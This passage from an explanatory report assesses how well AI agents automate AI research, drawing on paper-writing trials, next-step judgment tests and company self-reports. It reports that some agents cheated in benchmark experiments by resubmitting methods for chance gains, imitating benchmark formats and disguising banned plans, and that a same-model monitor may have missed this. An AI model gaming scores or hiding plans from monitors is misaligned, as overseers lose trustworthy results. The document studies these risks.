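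An agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work on the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave its paper on personas a 2 and its other paper a 1.

The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one bug in the surrounding software. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to run into errors they could not resolve.

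The agents' first ideas were also reasonable. Both reviewers thought the ideas resembled approaches they had tried early on themselves. The agents' work got worse after the first experiments failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and spent the rest of its time writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this "a huge leap".

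Both agents regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The agents' own review programs never recommended acceptance. They identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

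To test whether the software around the model had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days and had most of the same problems.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The authors had also spent months on their own studies, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. Still, the agents used their time and money poorly, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have produced a good paper.

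Nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended projects of this kind, so it is less clear how much these failures matter. Companies may get most of their gains by improving scores on known measures, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments did.

### Interpreting results and deciding what to trust

Anthropic has tested models on a smaller piece of judgment, the choice of what to do next. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work when the person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the person had done. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

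The test favours the model because Anthropic selected moments when the person had made a poor choice. On another 127 moments when the person had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% on poor choices and 20% on good ones, a model would beat the person more than half the time overall only if at least 68% of the person's choices were poor. The improvement between models is therefore better evidence than the success rate itself, though it also depends on a Claude model as the judge.

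If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are only weak evidence that they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well. Earlier work cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* found that, compared with experts, AI reviewers pay too much attention to technical correctness and too little to novelty.

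People can't always catch errors that models miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. In a self-improving loop, such an error could also affect how developers train the next model.

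Agents sometimes create false results on purpose. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a banned plan. The monitor flagged none of the winning methods, but it was the same model as the agents, Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things they did.

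### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure is for August and covers work done under human supervision. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the models overestimate Claude's contribution, the percentages will be too high, and if newer models rate the same work higher than older ones, the growth will be overstated.

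The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition leaves open how much human help the system may need. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

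By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. Agents were doing more of every kind of task than in January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. That share doesn't directly measure ability, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do their own planning.

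OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them, but the answers are also hard to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic report from February 2026, cites earlier research showing how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers. The review also objects that Anthropic's argument leaves out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. The measures above are consistent with that possibility, since agents can do much of the work while people still make the main decisions.

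### What can stand in for missing judgment

The most serious gap in current models' research ability is judgment when no score is available. They often fail to recognise that a result is weak, that an approach has failed or that a different experiment is worth running. They also have too few good ideas for problems that people have already studied thoroughly, as in Greenblatt's trial. Their coding ability rarely limits a project any more.

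People can fill much of this gap with fairly little time. Greenblatt expects large benefits from giving an agent 15 minutes of advice for each day it works, because many of its mistakes are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. At that rate, one person could in principle guide 32 projects in an eight-hour day. But his agents weren't very good at using advice, and somebody also has to read what they produce. At Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, human review of that code has become a bottleneck. The company also reports having far more new ideas and projects than its staff can pursue.

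Outside checks can replace judgment where people know what they want and can measure it. Chen and colleagues' agents needed no advice on which methods to try, but people had already used their judgment to choose several different benchmarks for each behaviour. People can't write a benchmark for a problem they haven't noticed. Deciding what would count as an answer is a large part of the research for questions like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

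More attempts help if each one takes little compute and there is a way to tell which was best. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each on one chip takes 75 chip-hours. If each test needed 1,000 chips for a week, the same search would take about 25 million chip-hours. Greenblatt also found that agents could make up for poor judgment by doing a project much more thoroughly than a person would, though this involved a lot of low-value work.

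Anthropic argues that good judgment may matter less than researchers like to think, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Greenblatt agrees that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with unremarkable judgment would speed it up a lot. But he thinks people would still have to provide ideas and some of the judgment. To replace people fully, models would have to get as much out of each expensive experiment as the best human researchers do. He thought that was at least several years away at the rate this ability was improving in early 2026.
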